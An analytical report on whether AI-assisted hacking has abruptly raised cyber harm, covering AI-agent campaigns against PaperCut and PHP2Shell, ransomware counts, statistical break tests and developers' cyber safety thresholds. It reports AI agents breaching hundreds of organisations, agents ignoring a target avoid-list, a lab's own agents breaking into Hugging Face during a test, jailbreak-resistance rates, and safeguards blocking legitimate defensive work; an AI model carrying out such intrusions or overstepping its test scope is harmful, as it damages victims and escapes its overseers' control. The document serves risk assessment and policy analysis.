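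The prices sellers ask for access to hacked networks would show whether cheaper exploits lead to more break-ins. If break-ins become easier, asking prices should fall while the number of networks for sale rises. If both fall, the more likely explanation is that fewer criminals are buying. Rapid7 would have to compare the same forums and victims of similar size each year, because otherwise a single new forum can obscure the trend.

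Exploits can also stop being scarce without any fall in brokers' prices. In spring 2026, two kits for taking over iPhones reached ordinary criminals, according to ForkLog. One of them, Coruna, contained 23 exploits for older versions of the phone's software and probably originated with an American defence contractor. In March, someone posted the other, DarkSword, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could copy it for free.

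## Whether real attacks have changed abruptly

Records of real attacks don't clearly show that cheaper exploits have already caused a jump in harm. Some campaigns since late 2025 have moved far faster than their victims could respond, but the monthly and yearly totals show no clear jump that AI would explain. These totals are too incomplete to rule out a moderate jump.

### Early cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected and stopped. Hackers who Anthropic believed were working for the Chinese state used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). They breached only a few of the targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*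 (2025).

If staff time was the group's only limit, automating that much of the work would let it attack five to ten times as many targets. These figures don't show whether it did, because they don't include how many targets it attacked before.

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack. A near miss like this does not add to recorded harm, even though it suggests that attackers had gained an important ability.

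### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, it released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already using, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Another campaign began four days later, and GreyNoise, a security firm that watches attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed it almost minute by minute.

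| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker creates an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Main campaign starts, with 11 organisations breached in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers breached |
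| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker eventually broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of tasks on their own, with a handful of apparent human interruptions.

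The later phases went less well for the attacker. The agents collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and more sensitive secrets from 147, but they gained full control of only 12 organisations' networks, or 3 percent of the identified victims. That percentage may understate what the agents could have done, because the attacker left many victims alone for days, and the 12 takeovers each took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes for an American high school.

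The attacker also had trouble controlling the agents. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the breached servers were in countries on that list. GreyNoise doesn't know why. A criminal who fears the local police has a reason to spend time supervising agents that make such mistakes.

People who expect a jump can point to the pace. The main campaign took 31 hours, and a school with one part-time technician can't respond in that time. The four hours from an empty workspace to the first victim are better evidence of AI's contribution than the 26 seconds, because ordinary software can run a finished exploit against a long list of targets in seconds. But the four hours don't show how much AI helped, because the attacker had the patch to study and nobody knows how long a skilled person would have needed for the same job.

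The gap between 395 break-ins and 12 takeovers matters more to those who expect a gradual rise. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access, so most of the harm may depend on people who had not yet acted.

The defenders point to the customers who escaped. The flaws affected versions of PaperCut that customers run on their own computers, and a patch had been available for four days. In at least one case, a filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the attack. But the 395 victims had not installed the patch in time, a weakness that critics of the third view emphasise.

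The campaign would hardly register in the time-to-exploit figures, since other attackers had used both flaws before the patch.

### PHP2Shell

About 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. In 2024, researchers found several worrying bugs in it but could not exploit them, so PHP's maintainers left them unfixed. In 2026, the security company Calif built working exploits with the help of AI (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The exploits relied on two flaws that researchers now call PHP2Shell. These flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, but they became dangerous because someone had gained the ability to exploit them.

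The maintainers gave patches to the largest web hosts under an embargo before a public release on 21 October, but details leaked early. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Cloudflare logged thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by late that evening.

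Almost none of the attempts to exploit PHP2Shell worked. Wordfence, which protects more than 5 million WordPress sites, had found no confirmed break-in by 22 October. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no successful attack either. Japanese banks still went offline, so the emergency caused disruption even where no attack succeeded.

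By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to exploit. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation and no widespread exploitation. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses sending attacks over five days, but the number of new addresses had levelled off at about 130 a day.

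A real attack had succeeded the day before. On 28 October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported that a suspected Chinese group had taken over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea on 25 October. Three were in an environment affiliated with the US government. The security firm Dream, which discovered the attack, found Claude Code and access to models from DeepSeek and Kimi on the group's equipment.

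The group had narrowed about 19,000 exposed devices down to 240 and taken over 25 of those (about 10 percent). GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts on its sensors by 28 October, of which only two succeeded. The targets differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, one capable group had a usable attack within days, while hundreds of other sources achieved almost nothing. The gradual view predicts this kind of spread among attackers.

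Defenders also did several things right. The embargo mostly held, and CrowdSec had a filter that blocked attacks nearly four hours before PHP released its fix. But Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit, and warns that many systems remain unpatched. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased exploit that works reliably on standard configurations. Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that researchers disclosed a related flaw in November that reopened the same route.

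By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle the question, because there would have been few break-ins if the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared or if the rush to patch had worked.

### WannaCry as a comparison

The clearest jump in the history of cybercrime came before capable AI. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had built and kept secret. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. WannaCry, which used the exploit to spread from computer to computer, appeared on 12 May. Within days, Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries.

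A chart of attackers' skills would not have predicted WannaCry, because a scarce exploit had become free and nobody needed to become more skilled. A forecast based on criminals' profits would also have missed it, since WannaCry's creators collected only about $140,000 in ransom, while widely cited estimates put the damage in the billions of dollars.

This history supports the claim that harm can jump, but weakens the claim that a jump would be a sign of AI. Leaks still happen, as when iPhone kits reached ordinary criminals in 2026. The PaperCut campaign, with 440 servers, was far smaller than the attacks that used one leaked exploit in 2017.

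With AI, an exploit can stop being scarce without a leak. The PaperCut attacker built one in an afternoon. Defenders are better off in that respect than in 2017, since they can at least test new models and anticipate this ability.

WannaCry was also a spike, with most of the damage coming from a single outbreak, whereas the sudden view concerns a permanently higher level of harm. The two can be hard to tell apart in yearly totals.

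### Ransomware and reported losses

Ransomware claims reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, but counts of the victims differ. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) gives 2,830, counted by the security firm Check Point. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives 2,627, from the research firm Comparitech, and *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports almost 3,000. The highest figure is about 14 percent above the lowest, so switching from one count to another could by itself produce an apparent rise of that size.

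A record high is weak evidence of a sudden jump, because any steadily growing series keeps setting records. Within the quarter, Check Point's count rose from 964 in July to 1,042 in August, then fell to 824 in September, which doesn't look like a lasting upward jump.

The number of active ransomware groups rose, however. Check Point counted 117 groups claiming victims in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second, and 42 of them had never done so before. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71 percent in the first quarter to 49 percent in the third. We would expect changes like these if AI were letting less skilled criminals start their own operations. But groups also split up and change their names, often after police action, so some of the new groups may be run by the same people as before.

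The counts come largely from websites where criminals name their victims, and victims who pay quickly may never appear there. A drop in the share of victims who pay can therefore raise the counts even if the number of attacks stays the same. For example, if criminals attack 1,000 organisations a month and name only those that refuse to pay, a fall in that share from 63 to 28 percent, as Chainalysis reported for 2025, would nearly double the number of named victims, from 370 to 720.

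That is unlikely to explain the latest record. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter, well within their usual variation, and that nearly 80 percent of its clients' incidents ended without a payment.

The average payment by Coveware's clients fell 45 percent, from about $1.9 million to $1.03 million, while the median rose 167 percent, from about $150,000 to $400,000. Whether payments appear to have jumped therefore depends on which measure is used. Coveware thinks large companies are refusing multimillion-dollar demands while criminals are asking medium-sized companies for more.

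Many of these attacks don't depend on software flaws. Coveware warns that several groups are phoning senior lawyers and tricking them into giving up data. AI may help with the deception, but getting better at writing exploits would not affect the number of these attacks. If a tenth of ransomware attacks began with a software flaw and AI doubled the number of those, total attacks would rise by only 10 percent.

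Victim counts also give a small company the same weight as a city's water supply. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that attackers hit dozens of water, wastewater and energy facilities in at least 12 American states that quarter. Connolly names Iran as the prime suspect and doesn't link the attacks to AI. Iran and Russia have also struck data centres with physical weapons, which Connolly takes as a hint that AI-assisted cyberattacks still have limited effect in practice. This is weak evidence, because a country at war may prefer damage that restoring a backup can't undo.

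Data on reported losses comes out even more slowly. The FBI's complaint centre publishes one total a year, so losses from 2026, when several models broke from the trend in hacking tests, will not appear in its figures until 2027.

### Testing for a break

A *change-point test* compares two explanations of a series. One is a single level throughout, and the other is one level before a certain month and a different level after it. For counts of attacks, let S₁ and S₂ be the totals before and after that month, m₁ and m₂ the monthly averages in those two periods, and m the average over the whole series. Then:

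G = 2 × [S₁ × ln(m₁/m) + S₂ × ln(m₂/m)]

G is zero if the two averages are equal, and it grows with the gap between them and with the amount of data. If the analyst picks the month in advance, attacks are independent of one another, and nothing has changed, G exceeds 3.8 about 5 percent of the time. An analyst who tries every month and keeps the largest G needs a limit of roughly 8.7 to hold false alarms to 5 percent, because each extra month tried is another chance of a false alarm.

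The table applies the test to the three lists of exploited flaws discussed earlier, comparing 2026 with 2025. The dividing line between the two years follows the organisations' reporting periods, so the test's limit is 3.8.

| List | Exploited flaws, 2025 | Exploited flaws, 2026 | Change in monthly average | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | 127 | 141 (8 months) | +67% | 17.3 |
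| VulnCheck | 884 | 495 (6 months) | +12% | 4.0 |
| CISA | 245 | 82 (6 months) | −33% | 10.5 |

All three lists pass the test, but CISA's passes because its count fell, so at least some of these results probably reflect how the organisations compile their lists.

The test also assumes that exploited flaws appear independently, which they don't. Attackers sometimes use several at once, and organisations may add them to their lists in batches. If the variance of the counts is three times what independence implies, G should be divided by three. With that correction, Google's list still passes with a G of 5.8, but G falls to 1.3 for VulnCheck's list and 3.5 for CISA's.

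Google's list is therefore reasonable evidence that the number of exploited flaws rose, but the rise may have been gradual. The formula compares a step with a flat line, so steady growth would also pass the test. If the number of exploited flaws had grown by about 5 percent every month since January 2025, the averages for the two periods would differ by about as much as Google's do. Testing for an abrupt change requires comparing the step with a sloping line, using each month's count.

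Ransomware counts vary so much from month to month that small jumps are hard to detect. If attacks were independent and averaged 943 a month, the monthly counts would have a standard deviation of about 31, but Check Point's three monthly counts had a standard deviation of about 110. With that much variation, analysts would need about 21 months of data on each side of a lasting 10 percent rise to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A lasting 50 percent rise would stand out within a month or two. Three months are too few to estimate the variation well, but the contrast is so large that better data would probably not reverse it.

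### Late reports and undetected attacks

Delays in discovering breaches can hide even a large jump at first. Suppose attackers breach 100 organisations every month until September and 200 a month from October. Investigators learn of half the breaches in the month they happen, another 30 percent a month later, and the last 20 percent the month after that. The table shows what investigators would see for each month of attack.

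| Month of attack | Actual breaches | Known by the end of October | Known by the end of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| September | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| October | 200 | 100 | 200 |

At the end of October, attacks appear no more frequent than in August, although they have doubled. Sorting the breaches by report date would also hide the sudden jump, because the monthly count would rise gradually from 100 in September to 150, 180 and 200 over the next three months.

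The PHP2Shell attack on 25 October became public after only three days. Other attacks take much longer to become public, and some never do. *Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) reports a 77 percent increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims, which may reflect more attacks, more secrecy among victims, or both.

Better detection can also cause a jump in recorded breaches. If investigators go from discovering 40 percent of breaches to 60 percent, the recorded number rises by half even if the actual number stays the same. This is a particular danger in 2026 because defenders are gaining new AI tools at the same time as attackers.

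Early reports can also be wrong about the cause. The security firm Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October, then retracted the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Insurers are well placed to settle the question because they know how many customers they cover and how much each claim costs. They could publish the number and cost of claims per 1,000 customers of similar size, grouped by the month of the break-in and counted a fixed time later, such as six months. They would also have to report changes in coverage, since a new exclusion could look like a fall in attacks.

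Separating claims by how the attacker got in would help isolate AI's effect on exploits. If police action or a change in victims' willingness to pay drives the totals, claims that begin with a software flaw should rise or fall at about the same rate as claims that begin with a stolen password. If cheaper exploits are the cause, claims that begin with a software flaw should rise much faster. The comparison would underestimate AI's overall effect if AI also made it easier to steal passwords.

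Analysts should choose the months to test before they see the data. Obvious candidates include April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview; June, when it released a similar model for general use; and the month when an open-weight model first matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A lasting rise in costs within a few months of one of these dates would support the sudden view, while a steady climb over several years would support the gradual one. If attempted attacks multiplied while the cost of claims stayed flat, the defenders' view would be the best supported.

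Investigators could start a smaller test now by following the 395 PaperCut victims for a year and recording how many lose data, pay a ransom or have to shut down. If only the 12 organisations whose networks the attacker fully controlled suffer serious losses, counting break-ins overstates the number of badly harmed victims 33-fold. If other criminals buy access to the rest, most of the campaign's harm will have come after GreyNoise published its count.

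## The danger thresholds now in force

Developers and governments have had to decide when to act without clear evidence from attack records. Most leading developers now have a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability levels and the company's response when a model reaches them. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, compares the levels that six companies had set for hacking by January 2026. The recurring dangers are a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself.

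### Attacker, harm, test and action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking. A model reaches High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model reaches Critical if it can build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

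Google DeepMind has a single level, cyber uplift level 1, which a model reaches by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The harm is measured against what would happen if people had no generative AI, whereas OpenAI's threshold is based on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level before it reaches Google's.

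Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Until early 2026, its policy mentioned cyber operations as a possible source of serious risk, but the company had not worked out a threshold or safeguards for them. It dropped cyber operations when it rewrote the policy on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum published a table that still included them. The four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and automated research.

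The European Union relies mostly on documents that the companies write themselves. Developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by the research organisation SaferAI, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. The code lists large-scale cyberattacks among the risks to assess, but each company defines its own measurable risk levels.

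California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has a number for harm but none for capability.

| Rule | Attacker | Harm | Test | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Not specified | Judgment based on several tests | Safeguards against misuse, and security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Not specified | Judgment based on several tests | Safeguards during development as well as release |
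| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Anyone the model helps | Additional harm "at severe scale" | No published number | Includes a recommended level of security for the model's weights |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | None specific to hacking |
| EU code of practice | Left to the company | Large-scale cyberattacks | Risk levels that the company defines | Give the AI Office a framework and follow it |
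| California SB 53 | Not specified | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Left to the company | Publish a framework and follow it |

A misuse threshold, as defined earlier, must specify both an attacker and a harm, and none of these rules fully specifies both. Amazon's comes closer on the attacker, describing "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. The Frontier Model Forum says that frameworks mostly cover unskilled attackers and generally leave out the most skilled groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm.

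Definitions of serious harm also differ widely. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Widely cited estimates of WannaCry's damage, in the billions of dollars, are above California's figure but far below OpenAI's. A company and a regulator could therefore agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether the danger warrants action.

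California's threshold is also per incident, so a large rise in small attacks could stay below it. If criminals used AI to carry out 25,000 more attacks a year, each costing society $200,000, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

### OpenAI's models at High and Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. Its models' best score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. When it classified GPT-5.5 as High in April, it added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published the test results.

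The first model at the higher level was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities. It tightened security and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the classification and described three kinds of evidence:

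- The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench. Because it might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August.
- During that second test, the model found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.
- In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and built exploits that took control of each.

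OpenAI released the model broadly on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Reaching Critical delayed the work and narrowed access but did not prevent a release. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power at first. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, the model refused 91.5 percent of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

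OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models during training and testing takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what those models use to run. OpenAI also warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

OpenAI was partly responding to an incident in July, when its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards. It is hard to tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed the company down.

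OpenAI had to use judgment in classifying the model. Its definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. The security company Irregular found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's classification and Irregular's finding may both be right, because developers have no agreed standard for "hardened". OpenAI took the cautious course by acting before it was certain.

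*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, described the High level as vague and the Critical level as "extremely high". A model reached Critical less than 17 months after OpenAI published that text, and only about six months after the first model reached High. A developer that needed a year to build safeguards and started when the first model reached High would have been only halfway through when a model reached Critical.

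### Anthropic's restrictions without a threshold

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated corporate network in April 2026, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that it met OpenAI's definition of High. The model triggered nothing in Anthropic's own policy because that policy had no cyber threshold. They use this contrast to argue for common thresholds.

But Anthropic, which had no threshold, imposed the tighter restriction. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. A company can evidently restrict a model without a threshold. Thresholds matter more to outsiders, who could not have used Anthropic's policy to predict the restriction or to check whether the company was right to release a model of the same class two months later.

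Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter on paper. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

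Anthropic made four more revisions by July, all smaller. In the first, made in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The others did not restore a cyber threshold, though Anthropic has kept extending its safeguards against hacking. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, extends them to cover new ways of breaking widely used encryption.

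In November, Anthropic used its freedom to pause. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In the same announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. The release pause affects criminals more directly because it keeps new models out of general use, while the training delay affects only a model that does not exist yet.

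### What counts as "material" uplift

Amazon's threshold requires "material uplift", Microsoft's requires "meaningful uplift", and Google's requires "sufficient uplift", but none of these terms is defined by a number. In the earlier example, a group broke into 12 of 100 test networks with ordinary software and 18 with an AI system added. Two evaluators could apply the same framework correctly and still disagree about whether that uplift is material, because it is a 50 percent increase but only six more networks.

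SaferAI's study measured how common this problem is by rating 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

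The frameworks scored particularly badly on quantitative criteria. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less for quantitative capability thresholds. None scored above 10 percent for quantitative safeguard standards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass the safeguards. Without such a standard, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether refusing 91.5 percent of harmful requests was enough to permit a release, or whether 80 percent would have been enough.

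Ten of the 12 companies also scored 10 percent or less on tracking changes outside their models, such as improvements in attackers' skills. This gap is serious for cybersecurity because an unchanged model becomes more dangerous if criminals find a cheaper way to run the rest of an attack.

These ratings measure written commitments rather than conduct. A decision like restricting Mythos Preview would earn no points unless the company had promised it in its framework. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that low scores may be natural in a young field, since older industries had decades to develop their practices.

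Developers can set numerical thresholds where they can agree on what to measure. OpenAI's threshold for a different category, AI that speeds up AI research, includes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

### The developers' case for judgment

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that words like "significant" are ambiguous and make companies' decisions hard to compare. But it argues that a single test result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and recommends that developers weigh several kinds of evidence together.

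One reason is that a model's score can be too high if it saw the answers in training, or too low if it lacked the right tools during the test. Developers also provide different tools, so their results are hard to compare. Puzzles give the model a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to work out.

An ability that is rare today may also become routine for defenders, so a numerical threshold that is sensible now could be wrong within a year. Anthropic makes a similar argument for not fixing its evaluations in advance, writing that it cannot yet specify which ones will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

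The results described earlier support much of this case. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but only 39 percent on a version with newer flaws, so it would have crossed a 50 percent threshold on the first version but not the second. Mythos Preview's success rate on the Firefox test fell from 72 to 4.4 percent without the two easiest flaws. A company that had tied its safeguards to a score on either test could have acted for the wrong reason or failed to act.

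But this is an argument against relying on one number, and companies could publish several. They could also specify in advance which result requires a review, who decides, and what evidence would reverse the decision. Judgment is also least reliable when the people exercising it lose money by delaying a release, as the Forum's members do.

OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a compromise. The company began to act when it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and kept gathering evidence for 25 days before deciding that it had. This approach requires the developer to show that a model is safe, but does not make the decision depend on a single score.

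### Minimum floors and false alarms

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, proposes a tiered set of common minimum standards that companies could tighten but not loosen. The higher tiers would depend on how well models find and exploit flaws in real software, and whether they can break into hardened targets by themselves.

A model would reach the lowest threshold if it completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, even once. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards. Before testing, evaluators would fix the number of runs and the software that directs the model. They would allow 100 million tokens per run.

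Anterola and colleagues chose this rule over a percentage because no model from before 2026 had completed the network, and because they would have had to justify any particular percentage. The rule is also less sensitive to small differences between reports. Evaluators have reported both two and three completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5, and both three and six for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 would have crossed a 25 percent threshold on the higher count but not the lower, whereas the proposed rule would have applied to both models in April whichever counts were used.

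A single lucky run can satisfy the rule, which is meant to prevent this. The rule requires the lower end of a standard confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the type of interval used (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25 percent.

If runs are independent, the chance of an alarm is:

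chance of an alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the model's true chance of completing the network and n is the number of runs. The table compares the proposed rule with a stricter one that requires two successes.

| True chance of completion | Any success in 10 runs | At least two successes in 10 runs | Any success in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 99% |
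| 20% | 89% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The success rate at which a model is likely to set off the alarm depends on the number of runs. With ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 6.7 percent has an even chance of setting it off. With 50 runs, a model with a rate of only 1.4 percent has the same chance. Requiring two successes instead of one would prevent most alarms for very weak models, but it would miss a model as good as GPT-5.5 more than a third of the time.

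Whether an alarm at a 1 percent success rate is false depends on its purpose. In the earlier example, criminals needed a 4 percent chance of success to break even, so they would lose money using a model at 1 percent. But a trigger level should be set below the point of danger, and an alarm at 1 percent is not obviously too early. If time horizons double every 4.7 months and Ord's model of constant failure rates holds, success would rise from 1 to 4 percent in about two and a half months, though defenders on real networks would give developers longer.

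False alarms would still use up developers' computing power on monitoring and lead models to refuse work that security staff need done. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, completed the network once in ten attempts but failed to run its own code on any ExploitBench target. If the successful run met the rule's conditions, the alarm would have gone off for a model that was poor at writing exploits. Evaluators would also have to test an open-weight model before its release.

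The rule can also miss dangerous models, because success on the network keeps rising with more tokens and researchers have not found where it stops.

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how strong the safeguards would have to be. They calculate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide harm. Keeping the increase below $1 billion would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. The lowest rung doesn't depend on these figures, which are illustrations rather than forecasts because the calculation ignores any benefit to defenders and most of its inputs are the researchers' own assumptions.

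Leading models passed that rung in the spring of 2026, so it is of limited use for them, and the harder policy choices now concern the higher rungs. No institution can yet enforce any of those. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, but not for adopting one that falls below a common floor. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's code of practice, or a successor to California's law, could eventually make the floors legally binding.

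## How to build evaluations that aim at a threshold

Most hacking tests start from a collection of tasks and count how many a model can do. A test aimed at a threshold starts from a harm and works back to whatever prevents it now. The method has five steps, shown here with the hospital example used earlier:

1. Name the attacker and the harm. Three people with ordinary programming skills shut down a regional hospital network for a week.
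2. Find the bottleneck. Suppose such groups can often get into an office computer, but staff nearly always notice them before they reach the medical systems.
3. Measure the bottleneck. Evaluators test how often a group with the AI system reaches those systems unnoticed, at a cost it could afford.
4. Set a trigger level far enough below the threshold for safeguards to be ready in time.
5. Fix the response in advance. The developer and the hospitals write down who will do what, and how quickly, once a model reaches the trigger.

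### Naming the attacker and the harm

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno, compares a threshold to a gate at the top of a ladder. Attackers already have some of the rungs, such as money, skill or access, and an AI system can supply others. With the same model, a government may reach the gate while a beginner remains far below it. Musheno therefore recommends separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states.

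The AI company Magic has an unusually specific threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that one of its criteria is whether a malicious person with a talented computer science student's skills, three months and $1 million of computing power has "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". "Substantial" is still vague, but evaluators can use the budget to decide how hard to try. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on AISI's Zero Energy network cost a median of $168, and $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at that price. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once in that many runs, even with a model that fails 999 times in 1,000.

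### Finding the bottleneck

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind looks for bottlenecks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They then used breach records and expert interviews to estimate which phases take attackers the most time, money and skill.

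For each bottleneck, Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much time the model saves, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the attacker still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets. These measurements feed into a score for how much easier the model makes attacks. They compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. They don't propose a score at which a developer must act, so the framework covers the first three steps better than the last two.

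They tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. The table gives the model's success rates by skill. The last column is based on the assumption that an attack succeeds only if all four skills work.

| Skill | Success rate | Increase in successful attacks if this rate rose to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% | 2.5-fold |
| Writing malicious software | 30% | 3.3-fold |
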